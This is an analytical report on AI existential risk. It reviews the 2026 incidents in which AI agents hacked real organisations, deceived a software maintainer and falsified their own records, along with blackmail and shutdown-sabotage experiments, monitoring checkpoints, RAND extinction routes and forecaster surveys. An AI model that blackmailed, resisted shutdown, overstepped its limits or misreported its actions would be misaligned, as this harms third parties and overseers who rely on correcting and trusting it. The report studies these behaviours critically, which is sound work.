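OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model, and adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. That seems right, since the agents pursued an aim nobody intended them to have.

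The investigators list the limits of their own account. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too long for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine earlier incidents in training, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. The scale of the attack is well established, but the explanation of why the agents did it rests partly on what the agents wrote about themselves.

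### Two more sets of tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest incident was in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The machines did have internet access, because Anthropic and an outside testing company had misunderstood each other about how to set them up.

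Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. In all four its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
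- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic found no evidence that a model was pursuing its own goal and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company was judging its own product, but the false instructions explain much of the models' behavior. They explain Opus 4.7's behavior least well, because it continued even after its reasoning had corrected the mistake.

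Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total covers every run in which Claude might have reached the internet, including runs in which it never did, so Claude could misbehave more often than that if it had the chance.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a worse result in fewer runs. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in July. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond their assigned task and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

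In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look innocent. It also left notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

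AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. But agents sometimes overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly. The agent had no instructions for or against deceiving people, and AISI could not establish when, if ever, it reasoned as though the people it was deceiving were real.

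The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genies in stories who grant a wish exactly as worded. The name suits all three sets of incidents, because in each one people chose the goal and the machine used a method that they would have forbidden if they had thought of it. The paper-clip machine in Nick Bostrom's story does the same on a vastly larger scale. The incidents therefore support the story's premise that a machine can do serious wrong without malice, but not its other premise, that the machine could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

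### Blackmail and shutdown in the laboratory

In a controlled experiment, researchers can change one condition at a time and see whether the behaviour changes, whereas an accident has no control group to compare against.

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues for Anthropic, tested 16 leading models. Each model managed email for an invented company, and learned from the messages that an executive was going to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the company's goals and the model's, blackmail almost disappeared. The blackmail was therefore a response to the threat or the conflict, and not simply to finding a secret.

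But the researchers had written the scenario so that the model had very few options other than blackmail, and a model might recognise such a scenario as fiction. To test for this, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the trials in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This counts against the model merely playing along. It also suggests that models may look safer in tests than they are, at least when they can recognise a test.

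Palisade Research, a nonprofit, ran a simpler experiment in 2025. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them midway that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 runs out of 100. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in 7 out of 100.

For o3, at least, the resistance to shutdown in these figures seems to have come mostly from confusion about what people wanted, rather than an instinct for survival. The model had been told to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind stated that the shutdown took priority, the resistance vanished. The same confusion could lead a more powerful system to do great damage, but people can fix it by giving clearer instructions.

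### Lessons from chimpanzees

A year before AISI reported its own incident, a group of its researchers published a sceptical review of such experiments, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). They compared research on AI "scheming", or covertly pursuing misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would interpret for Nim's wild relatives. Unlike others, Terrace recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting the signs without noticing. Nim's longest sentence had 16 signs, nearly all repeated demands for an orange. He had apparently learned that he would get food if he kept signing.

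Summerfield and colleagues found the same weaknesses in research on scheming. Researchers relied on striking anecdotes, left out control conditions, proposed vague theories, and assumed what they were trying to prove by using words such as "wants" and "knows". In one well-known experiment, the researchers told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered, then reported that it would disable an oversight mechanism. This is useful evidence that the model can do so, but it doesn't show that the model would tend to do so without encouragement. Summerfield and colleagues take the danger seriously and want better experiments.

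Their criticism applies to some of the evidence from 2026. When one of OpenAI's agents greeted the message board with "OH MY GOD!", the words were poor evidence that it felt excited, because language models learn from human writing and people write that when they make a discovery. The incidents are also anecdotes in the sense that nobody varied the conditions.

However, the incidents are better evidence about propensity than the experiments that Summerfield and colleagues reviewed. AISI's agent, given a difficult exercise and internet access, deceived a stranger and kept up the deception, although no researcher had written a scenario in which that was the obvious move. AISI says such deception was largely theoretical until recently.

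Predicting the next incident requires knowing why agents overstep their limits, even though a company whose computers an agent has broken into is harmed whether or not the agent really wanted anything. If agents overstep mostly when their tasks are impossible, careful test design will prevent most incidents, but if they do so whenever a forbidden method works better, the problem will grow as they become more capable. The evidence so far fits a mixture of the two. It falls well short of showing that some kind of AI system inherently develops purposes of its own, which is the discovery Ernest Davis said would change his mind.

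The scenarios also assume that people can't get rid of the AI, which did not happen in these incidents. OpenAI's agents did not keep running after their test, and the attack on Hugging Face subsided after many of their runs ended on 12 July. Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself to an outside computer.

### Could AI kill everyone?

An AI system that had escaped human control would still need a way to kill people. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND spent part of 2025 looking for one, considering only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. Vermeer describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human existence, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this in three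 ways.

Even if an AI system fired all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There would be less smoke than the dust and ash from the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all of the world's farmland.

They could not rule out disease. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens might come closer to killing everyone. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves, which is in some ways harder than starting a pandemic.

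The third route was to overheat the planet deliberately. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth too hot to live on. The RAND team considered this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis. But The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's report as also finding it "unclear how AI might be instrumental". Somebody would have to run an enormous chemical industry in secret for years, and it is difficult to see how an AI system would hide the factories.

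RAND concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes:

- an aim that requires everyone to die;
- control over physical systems, such as laboratories, factories or weapons;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Only the third has been observed at all, and only in an early form. AISI's agent invented false identities, but they did not fool the maintainer. The fourth is probably the furthest off. AI depends on people to make its chips, in a few very complicated factories, and to operate its power stations. The RAND report says that if a pandemic killed the operators, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". A system clever enough to plan the pandemic would presumably notice this and wait. In "AI 2027", the machines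 avoid the problem by building a robot economy before they kill anyone. This makes the story more consistent, but it also relies on a robot economy that nobody has built.

A weakness of the study is that it tested only for extinction and left out scenarios in which people survive but permanently lose control. Conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. Japan, for example, surrendered in 1945 after losing roughly 4 per cent of its population. A machine that had gained such control could take as long as it liked over its next steps, so the practical obstacles that RAND found would matter less. However, it is even less clear how a machine would gain control than how it would cause extinction, and an occupying army also needs supplies.

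RAND also concluded that extinction would require an actor that intended it, but this doesn't follow for every scenario. Sailors who landed on Mauritius wiped out the dodo within a century without intending to, largely through the pigs and rats they brought. An AI that took over the Earth's surface for some other purpose might cause human extinction in the same way. But that would require industry on a planetary scale, so this scenario depends even more than a plague does on physical powers that AI doesn't have.

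### Novices in a laboratory

If AI systems can't work in a laboratory, people might do the work for them. A chatbot could make an engineered pandemic more likely by teaching the necessary skills to someone who lacks them. Language models already outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether the models also help beginners do laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

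Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters on dangerous biology. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants received no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

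Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Because only nine people succeeded, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or multiplying it by 2.6.

Other measurements were more favourable to AI. People with access to AI got further on average and did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Of these people, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without AI. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models were weakest at designing DNA, where they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.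 Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is direct evidence about a step that most writers have had to guess about. In 2025 AI did not give beginners the skills of a virologist, and its high scores on written tests had given a misleading impression of how much it would help them. The trial is weaker evidence about 2026, because the best models can now complete much longer tasks. It also doesn't show how much AI would help someone with a biology degree and a few years' practice, who would have less to learn and would be more like the people who have worked on biological weapons.

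### Carlsmith's chain

In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, broke the whole path from current AI to catastrophe into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The premises cover the period up to 2070, and he estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The systems he had in mind would make plans, understand their own place in the world, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business, hacking and persuasion.

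| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
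| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith did not treat this as a measurement, and within about a year he had raised his overall figure to more than 10 per cent.

The table shows how much new evidence could change the total. Rising time horizons support the premise that people can build such systems, and companies' heavy spending supports the premise about incentives. But even if both premises were certain, the total would rise only to 9.9 per cent, the product of the other four probabilities. Someone who thought the damage very unlikely to grow into a permanent loss of power, and so lowered that probability from 40 per cent to 4, would then get a total of 1 per cent.

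The incidents of 2026 are relevant to the premise about safe versions because they show that leading companies have built models that are useful but misaligned in some situations. They don't show that safe versions are much harder to build, because companies have only begun to fix the faults they found. The incidents also haven't caused anything close to a trillion dollars of damage. Only argument supports the step to a permanent loss of power, and the forecast is most sensitive to opinion about that step.

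### How chains of probabilities mislead

Splitting a danger into a long chain of steps can make it look less likely than it is. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50 per cent chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2 per cent chance overall, but he won the nomination. The calculation treated the stages as independent, although whatever carried him through the early ones was likely to help him in the later ones too.

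An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose a disaster takes six steps, and the world is equally likely to be dangerous, where each step has a 90 per cent chance of happening, or safe, where each has a 10 per cent chance. A forecaster who doesn't know which world he lives in would give each step 50 per cent, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6 per cent. But the disaster has a 53 per cent chance of happening in the dangerous world and almost no chance in the safe one, so its real probability is the average of the two, about 27 per cent.

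Carlsmith made each probability depend on the earlier premises, which avoids this mistake in principle but is hard to do in practice. To estimate the chance that the damage grows into a permanent loss of human power, he had to imagine a world in which misaligned machines had already done a trillion dollars of damage. Most people imagining such a world probably don't adjust their expectations enough. A single chain of premises also leaves out other routes to the same end, such as a dictator who deliberately uses AI to seize power.

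A chain of estimates can also make a danger look larger. People who know nothing about a premise tend to give it a middling probability, and the product of a few middling probabilities can still be sizeable. In the case of grey goo, someone might give even odds to each of three steps: engineers will build assemblers, one will escape, and it will then outcompete living things. Multiplying these correctly gives a 12.5 per cent chance of catastrophe from a machine that nobody knows how to build, but all three inputs are guesses.

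Leaving out a step also inflates the result, because it treats the step as certain. Carlsmith's table has no separate line for RAND's requirement that the machines survive without human maintenance, so readers have to remember to include it when they judge whether the loss of power would be permanent.

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely, when it should make it seem less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher figure, although a break after an invasion is only one way a break could happen. A doomsday scenario that includes dates and drones may seem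 more likely than it should for the same reason.

These errors don't reliably cancel out. A forecaster can reduce them by using fewer and clearer premises, asking what the premises have in common, and saying which numbers come from observation. Carlsmith did most of this, so a critic can disagree with one of his numbers without dismissing the whole argument.

### Checkpoints

To dominate the world, an AI system would have to acquire money, computers, allies and machines, and people could notice and intervene at any of these steps. Torben Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). If each of five checkpoints independently had an even chance of catching the system, it would get past all of them only about 3 per cent of the time.

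The usual reply is that the checkpoints wouldn't be independent. A system that could deceive one group of overseers could probably deceive the next, much as whatever got Trump through one stage helped him through another. To stop the danger, people must also notice it, still be able to act, and be willing to, which might mean giving up a valuable product.

In 2026 people were slow to notice incidents but acted quickly once they had. Anthropic found its earliest incident about three months after it happened, and neither of the two victims it had reached by then knew of the break-in. At AISI, agents had been overstepping for up to three days before a security alert went off, and staff then shut down every run within an hour. OpenAI's agents were harder to monitor than these cases suggest, because they also worked on falsifying the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale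 false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, so overseers who rely on those records have a weaker check on the agents than they think.

Ordinary precautions also worked. The software registry automatically removed Mythos 5's harmful package after about an hour, and a member of the public who was suspicious of code from AISI's agent opened it only in a secure environment. But AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert.

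One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that might also be the last. If the next generation of models hides its misbehaviour better, people may see fewer incidents just as the danger grows. More capable models may also misbehave less, as Anthropic cautiously hopes because its newest model was the one that stopped. Three incidents are too few to show which will happen.

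How many chances people get to catch and correct problems also depends on how fast AI improves. If it takes ten years to go from agents that cheat on tests to systems that could run an economy, there will be many more failures to learn from, most of them survivable. AISI and Anthropic both tightened their monitoring within weeks of the July incidents. But if AI speeds up AI research so much that this takes only a few months, engineers may still be investigating one model's failures when its successor is already in use.

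## How do estimates of AI risk compare with estimates for other technologies?

Nobody has observed the last steps of an AI catastrophe, so comparing its risk with that of nuclear war or an engineered plague depends on people's judgement. Researchers have been collecting such judgements for about a decade. Forecasters who compared the dangers mostly ranked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, but they disagreed enormously about how likely AI was to cause it.

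### The tournament of 2022

The most careful comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons and similar subjects.

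Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The institute later merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and finally had the teams respond to one another's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout and typically spent dozens of hours on the work, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

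Nobody can be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, so for distant questions the institute paid people for predicting what other participants would say. It also rewarded explanations that helped others forecast better. These rewards gave participants a reason to try hard, but they could earn money by correctly guessing the crowd's opinion even if the crowd was wrong.

These were the median estimates in October 2022 of the chance that each danger would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100:

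| Cause | Experts in that field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and a hundred times theirs for engineered pathogens. But both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

The ranking changed when the institute asked about a smaller disaster, the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Superforecasters put nuclear war first, at 4 per cent, and AI at about 2 per cent. This makes sense if they could easily see how a nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people but not how it would kill the last few thousand.

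The institute had hoped that knowledgeable people and good forecasters would reach agreement through debate, but Scott Alexander, Steven Pinker's opponent in the 2026 dispute, wrote in *The Extinction Tournament* that they didn't. The institute tried again with 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, who spent about eight weeks on the question. It reported in 2024 that the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20 per cent, and the sceptics at about 0.1 per cent. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics also thought a very bad outcome from AI was fairly likely within the next thousand years.

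### What the forecasters got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's full analysis, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

Both groups badly underestimated how fast AI would progress. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Two companies' systems reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, on a set of questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent. Participants expected faster progress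 in capturing carbon dioxide from the air than occurred, so their AI forecasts did not simply reflect pessimism about technology.

Whether the superforecasters' figure for extinction is also much too low depends on how they arrived at it. Suppose a superforecaster thought there was a 50 per cent chance that AI powerful enough to kill everyone would exist by 2100, and a 0.76 per cent chance that it would then do so. Multiplying these gives 0.38 per cent. If he became certain that the powerful AI was coming, his estimate would only double, to 0.76 per cent. To reach the experts' 3 per cent, he would also have to think the AI more likely to kill everyone, and results from a mathematics competition would not show that.

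The institute found no clear sign that people who did better on the resolved questions were more or less worried about extinction, so the track records give outsiders little reason to choose one group's estimate over the other's.

Superforecasters have since revised their expectations about how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of a survey it ran in April and May 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Experts predicted that the longest task AI would complete at that reliability by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. METR published a result of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

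### Ord's scale

The philosopher Toby Ord, who helped to write the criticism of the collider safety reports, published his own estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He gave the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years:

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
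| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Ord's figures cover a permanent collapse or loss of control as well as extinction, so they should be somewhat higher than the tournament's. His figure for AI is more than three times the experts' and about 26 times the superforecasters'. His figure for nuclear war is lower than the experts', even though it covers more kinds of disaster. He thought AI was a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas both tournament groups put the ratio at about five.

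Ord warned that his numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and they rest on different kinds of evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids and craters, so the last row is close to a measurement. He has explained the first row as roughly a 50 per cent chance that machines will surpass people within the century, multiplied by a 20 per cent chance that people will then lose control of them. There is no record of such events to check the 20 per cent against. Readers could easily forget this difference when both estimates appear in the same table.

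### What AI researchers say

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In the first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. The median was still 5 per cent in 2023.

AI Impacts released its newest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, had doubled to 10 per cent. The average was 18.3 per cent because some respondents gave very high figures. About a quarter put the chance at 25 per cent or more, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or less.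 Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is fair as a description of the figures, but most respondents do agree that the chance is not negligible.

The researchers answered in December 2024, so the increase can't be a reaction to the attack on Hugging Face or the resignations of 2026. Their answers were also already old when AI Impacts published them.

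The researchers' 10 per cent is not directly comparable with the tournament experts' 3 per cent, because the survey question also covered humanity losing power without dying out and had no deadline. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is for extinction alone within a decade, so he is considerably more worried than a researcher who gave 10 per cent in the survey.

### How 5 per cent and 3 per cent can both be true

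A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3 per cent named an existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not".

This is compatible with the median of 5 per cent from 2023, because the 5 per cent is a probability and the 3 per cent is a share of people. A researcher might think that AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity and will almost certainly spread convincing lies on a large scale. She may well name the lies as her greatest worry. If every researcher answered as she did, the median for extinction would be 5 per cent, yet nobody would name it as their main worry.

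The newest AI Impacts survey shows the same pattern within a single group of respondents. Asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

The 3 per cent is still informative. A 5 per cent chance that everyone dies means about 400 million expected deaths, and one might expect someone who firmly believed that estimate to mention it first. Perhaps many researchers aren't very confident in their estimates, or they think the danger is too distant or too far beyond their control to worry about every day.

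*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over three anonymous rounds, and showed them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts judged 18 of the risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030. "Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, whereas the tournament's smaller disaster required the deaths of one in ten. This lower threshold helps make the finding sound more alarming than any in the other studies. The most common concern was weapons and cyberattacks, which 27 per cent of the experts named among their top three, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

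IDM adds that the earlier tournament put the chance of extinction from AI near 3 per cent. That was the experts' estimate, and the article does not mention that the superforecasters' estimate was eight times lower.

### Who counts as an expert?

No profession has direct experience with human extinction. AI researchers know how the systems work, but most have never studied epidemics, deterrence or how societies collapse. Superforecasters have shown skill at predicting near-term events. It is unclear whether either kind of knowledge helps much in predicting extinction as far ahead as 2100.

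Views of AI risk vary even among AI researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 prominent researchers, of whom 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than those at universities. Their views deserve attention because they have seen unreleased systems, but people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to take a job building it. The AI Impacts survey probably includes too few company researchers, because it draws names from conferences where their employers now publish less.

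Estimates can also depend on who chooses to answer. Visitors to a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average probability of 50.5 per cent when asked nearly the same question that AI Impacts had put to researchers in 2023. The researchers' average was 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection among the audience.

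AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for its newest survey and got replies from about a tenth of them. A common suspicion is that unworried people give up halfway through, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the median in the 2023 survey would have stayed at 5 per cent even if the least worried 5 per cent had quit and another 5 per cent had then skipped the question. This doesn't account for people who never started. About 760 researchers, just under 4 per cent of the addresses, are known to have given a chance of at least 10 per cent in the newest survey. The people who didn't reply may well hold similar views to those who did, but nobody has shown this.

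Some critics distrust the people who run the surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts has received money from funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has long campaigned on AI's existential risks. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that it is important to know whether researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. The tournament had a related problem, since about four in ten of its experts had attended an effective altruism event, compared with about one in ten of its superforecasters. That could explain part of the gap between the two groups, although people may also join the movement because they have studied the risks and found them serious.

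### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation could be fully automated. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, yet the median date they gave for a 50% chance was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for jobs. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year difference. If wording changes experts' dates this much, their estimates of the probability of extinction deserve at least as much suspicion.

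The Forecasting Research Institute found a far bigger effect when it surveyed the public. People who answered in percentages put the chance of extinction from AI at a few per cent. When the institute instead asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, the median fell to well below one in a million. People who answer in percentages tend to choose familiar whole numbers, so someone who means "very unlikely" may write 1 per cent without meaning one in a hundred.

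Researchers can also misreport an answer. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of their fellow panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23 per cent of the other panellists to call it rapid. The institute corrected the report after a blogger called titotal objected, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

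The tournament's ranking of AI above nuclear war is probably more reliable than either group's percentages, because wording that raises or lowers every estimate may still leave the dangers in the same order.

### No extinctions to learn from

Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong. A weather forecaster can check whether it rained on about 30 per cent of the days when she gave a 30 per cent chance of rain, but no one can check forecasts of human extinction this way.

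The risk of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate from smaller disasters. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers extrapolating from deaths that AI has already caused, as analysts have done with terrorist attacks. There are too few such deaths to establish a trend, and any estimate based on them would be very low. It would also describe today's AI rather than the future systems that people fear.

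Success on ordinary questions is a poor test of skill with tiny probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of many unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Even if 1 per cent were right, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that none of 300 such events happened. It would therefore take roughly 300 resolved questions to show with much confidence that the forecaster was exaggerating, and the tournament had only 38 resolved questions of all kinds.

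Geoffrey Hinton defended Hubinger's estimate in an interview but also said that nobody knows how to estimate the danger, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

### Should governments use the numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of AI existential risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with fires, but no past events are similar enough to use for AI. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of physics to predict an asteroid's path, but no comparable theory predicts what an advanced AI would do. The third is personal judgement, and they argue that writing a judgement as a percentage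 makes it look like knowledge. They think governments need a stronger justification than personal judgement to restrict what people may do.

This is a strong argument against treating Ord's one in ten, or the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, as a measurement. It doesn't show that the risk is small, because nobody can be confident that a danger is negligible if it can't be estimated.

Defenders of forecasting reply that a government which declines to give a number still acts as though it had one. Suppose a rule on AI would cost $10 billion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the government values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, as American regulators roughly do, the rule is worth its cost whenever

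p × 0.1 × 8 billion × $10 million > $10 billion,

where p is the probability of extinction without the rule. This works out at any p above about one in 800,000. A minister who rejects the rule as too expensive, while accepting these other figures, is therefore behaving as if the risk were smaller than that. If she said her estimate aloud, other people could at least ask her for her reasons.

She may also reject the rule because she doubts that it would reduce the risk, or fears that it would make matters worse. In either case, her decision reveals little about how large she thinks the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor could also answer that governments already ignore the possibility of an alien invasion without estimating its probability. Governments judge that nothing known about aliens calls for a policy, and a probability estimate would not improve that judgement.

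Policymakers may not need a precise estimate for this calculation. The experts' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent are both thousands of times higher than one in 800,000, so the rule would pass on either. But a rule against grey goo would also pass if somebody invented a one in 100,000 chance of it, so passing doesn't show that there is any evidence for the number used.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that policymakers don't have to ask for a single probability. He accepts that subjective expert judgement may be the best evidence available, and recommends other ways to express how uncertain it is. For example, an expert who gives a range from 0.1 to 20 per cent conveys how little anyone knows more honestly than one who says 4 per cent.

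Without numbers, people compare dangers by how they feel, which leads to its own errors. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, James Hammitt, who directs Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. Broad and Metz also write that a single gallon of anthrax, "if suitably distributed", could end human life on Earth. Distributing it would mean getting spores into the lungs of 8 billion people. Any comparison of this risk with AI should include an estimate of how likely it is that somebody could do this.

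## How should a risk be treated when its evidence is incomplete?

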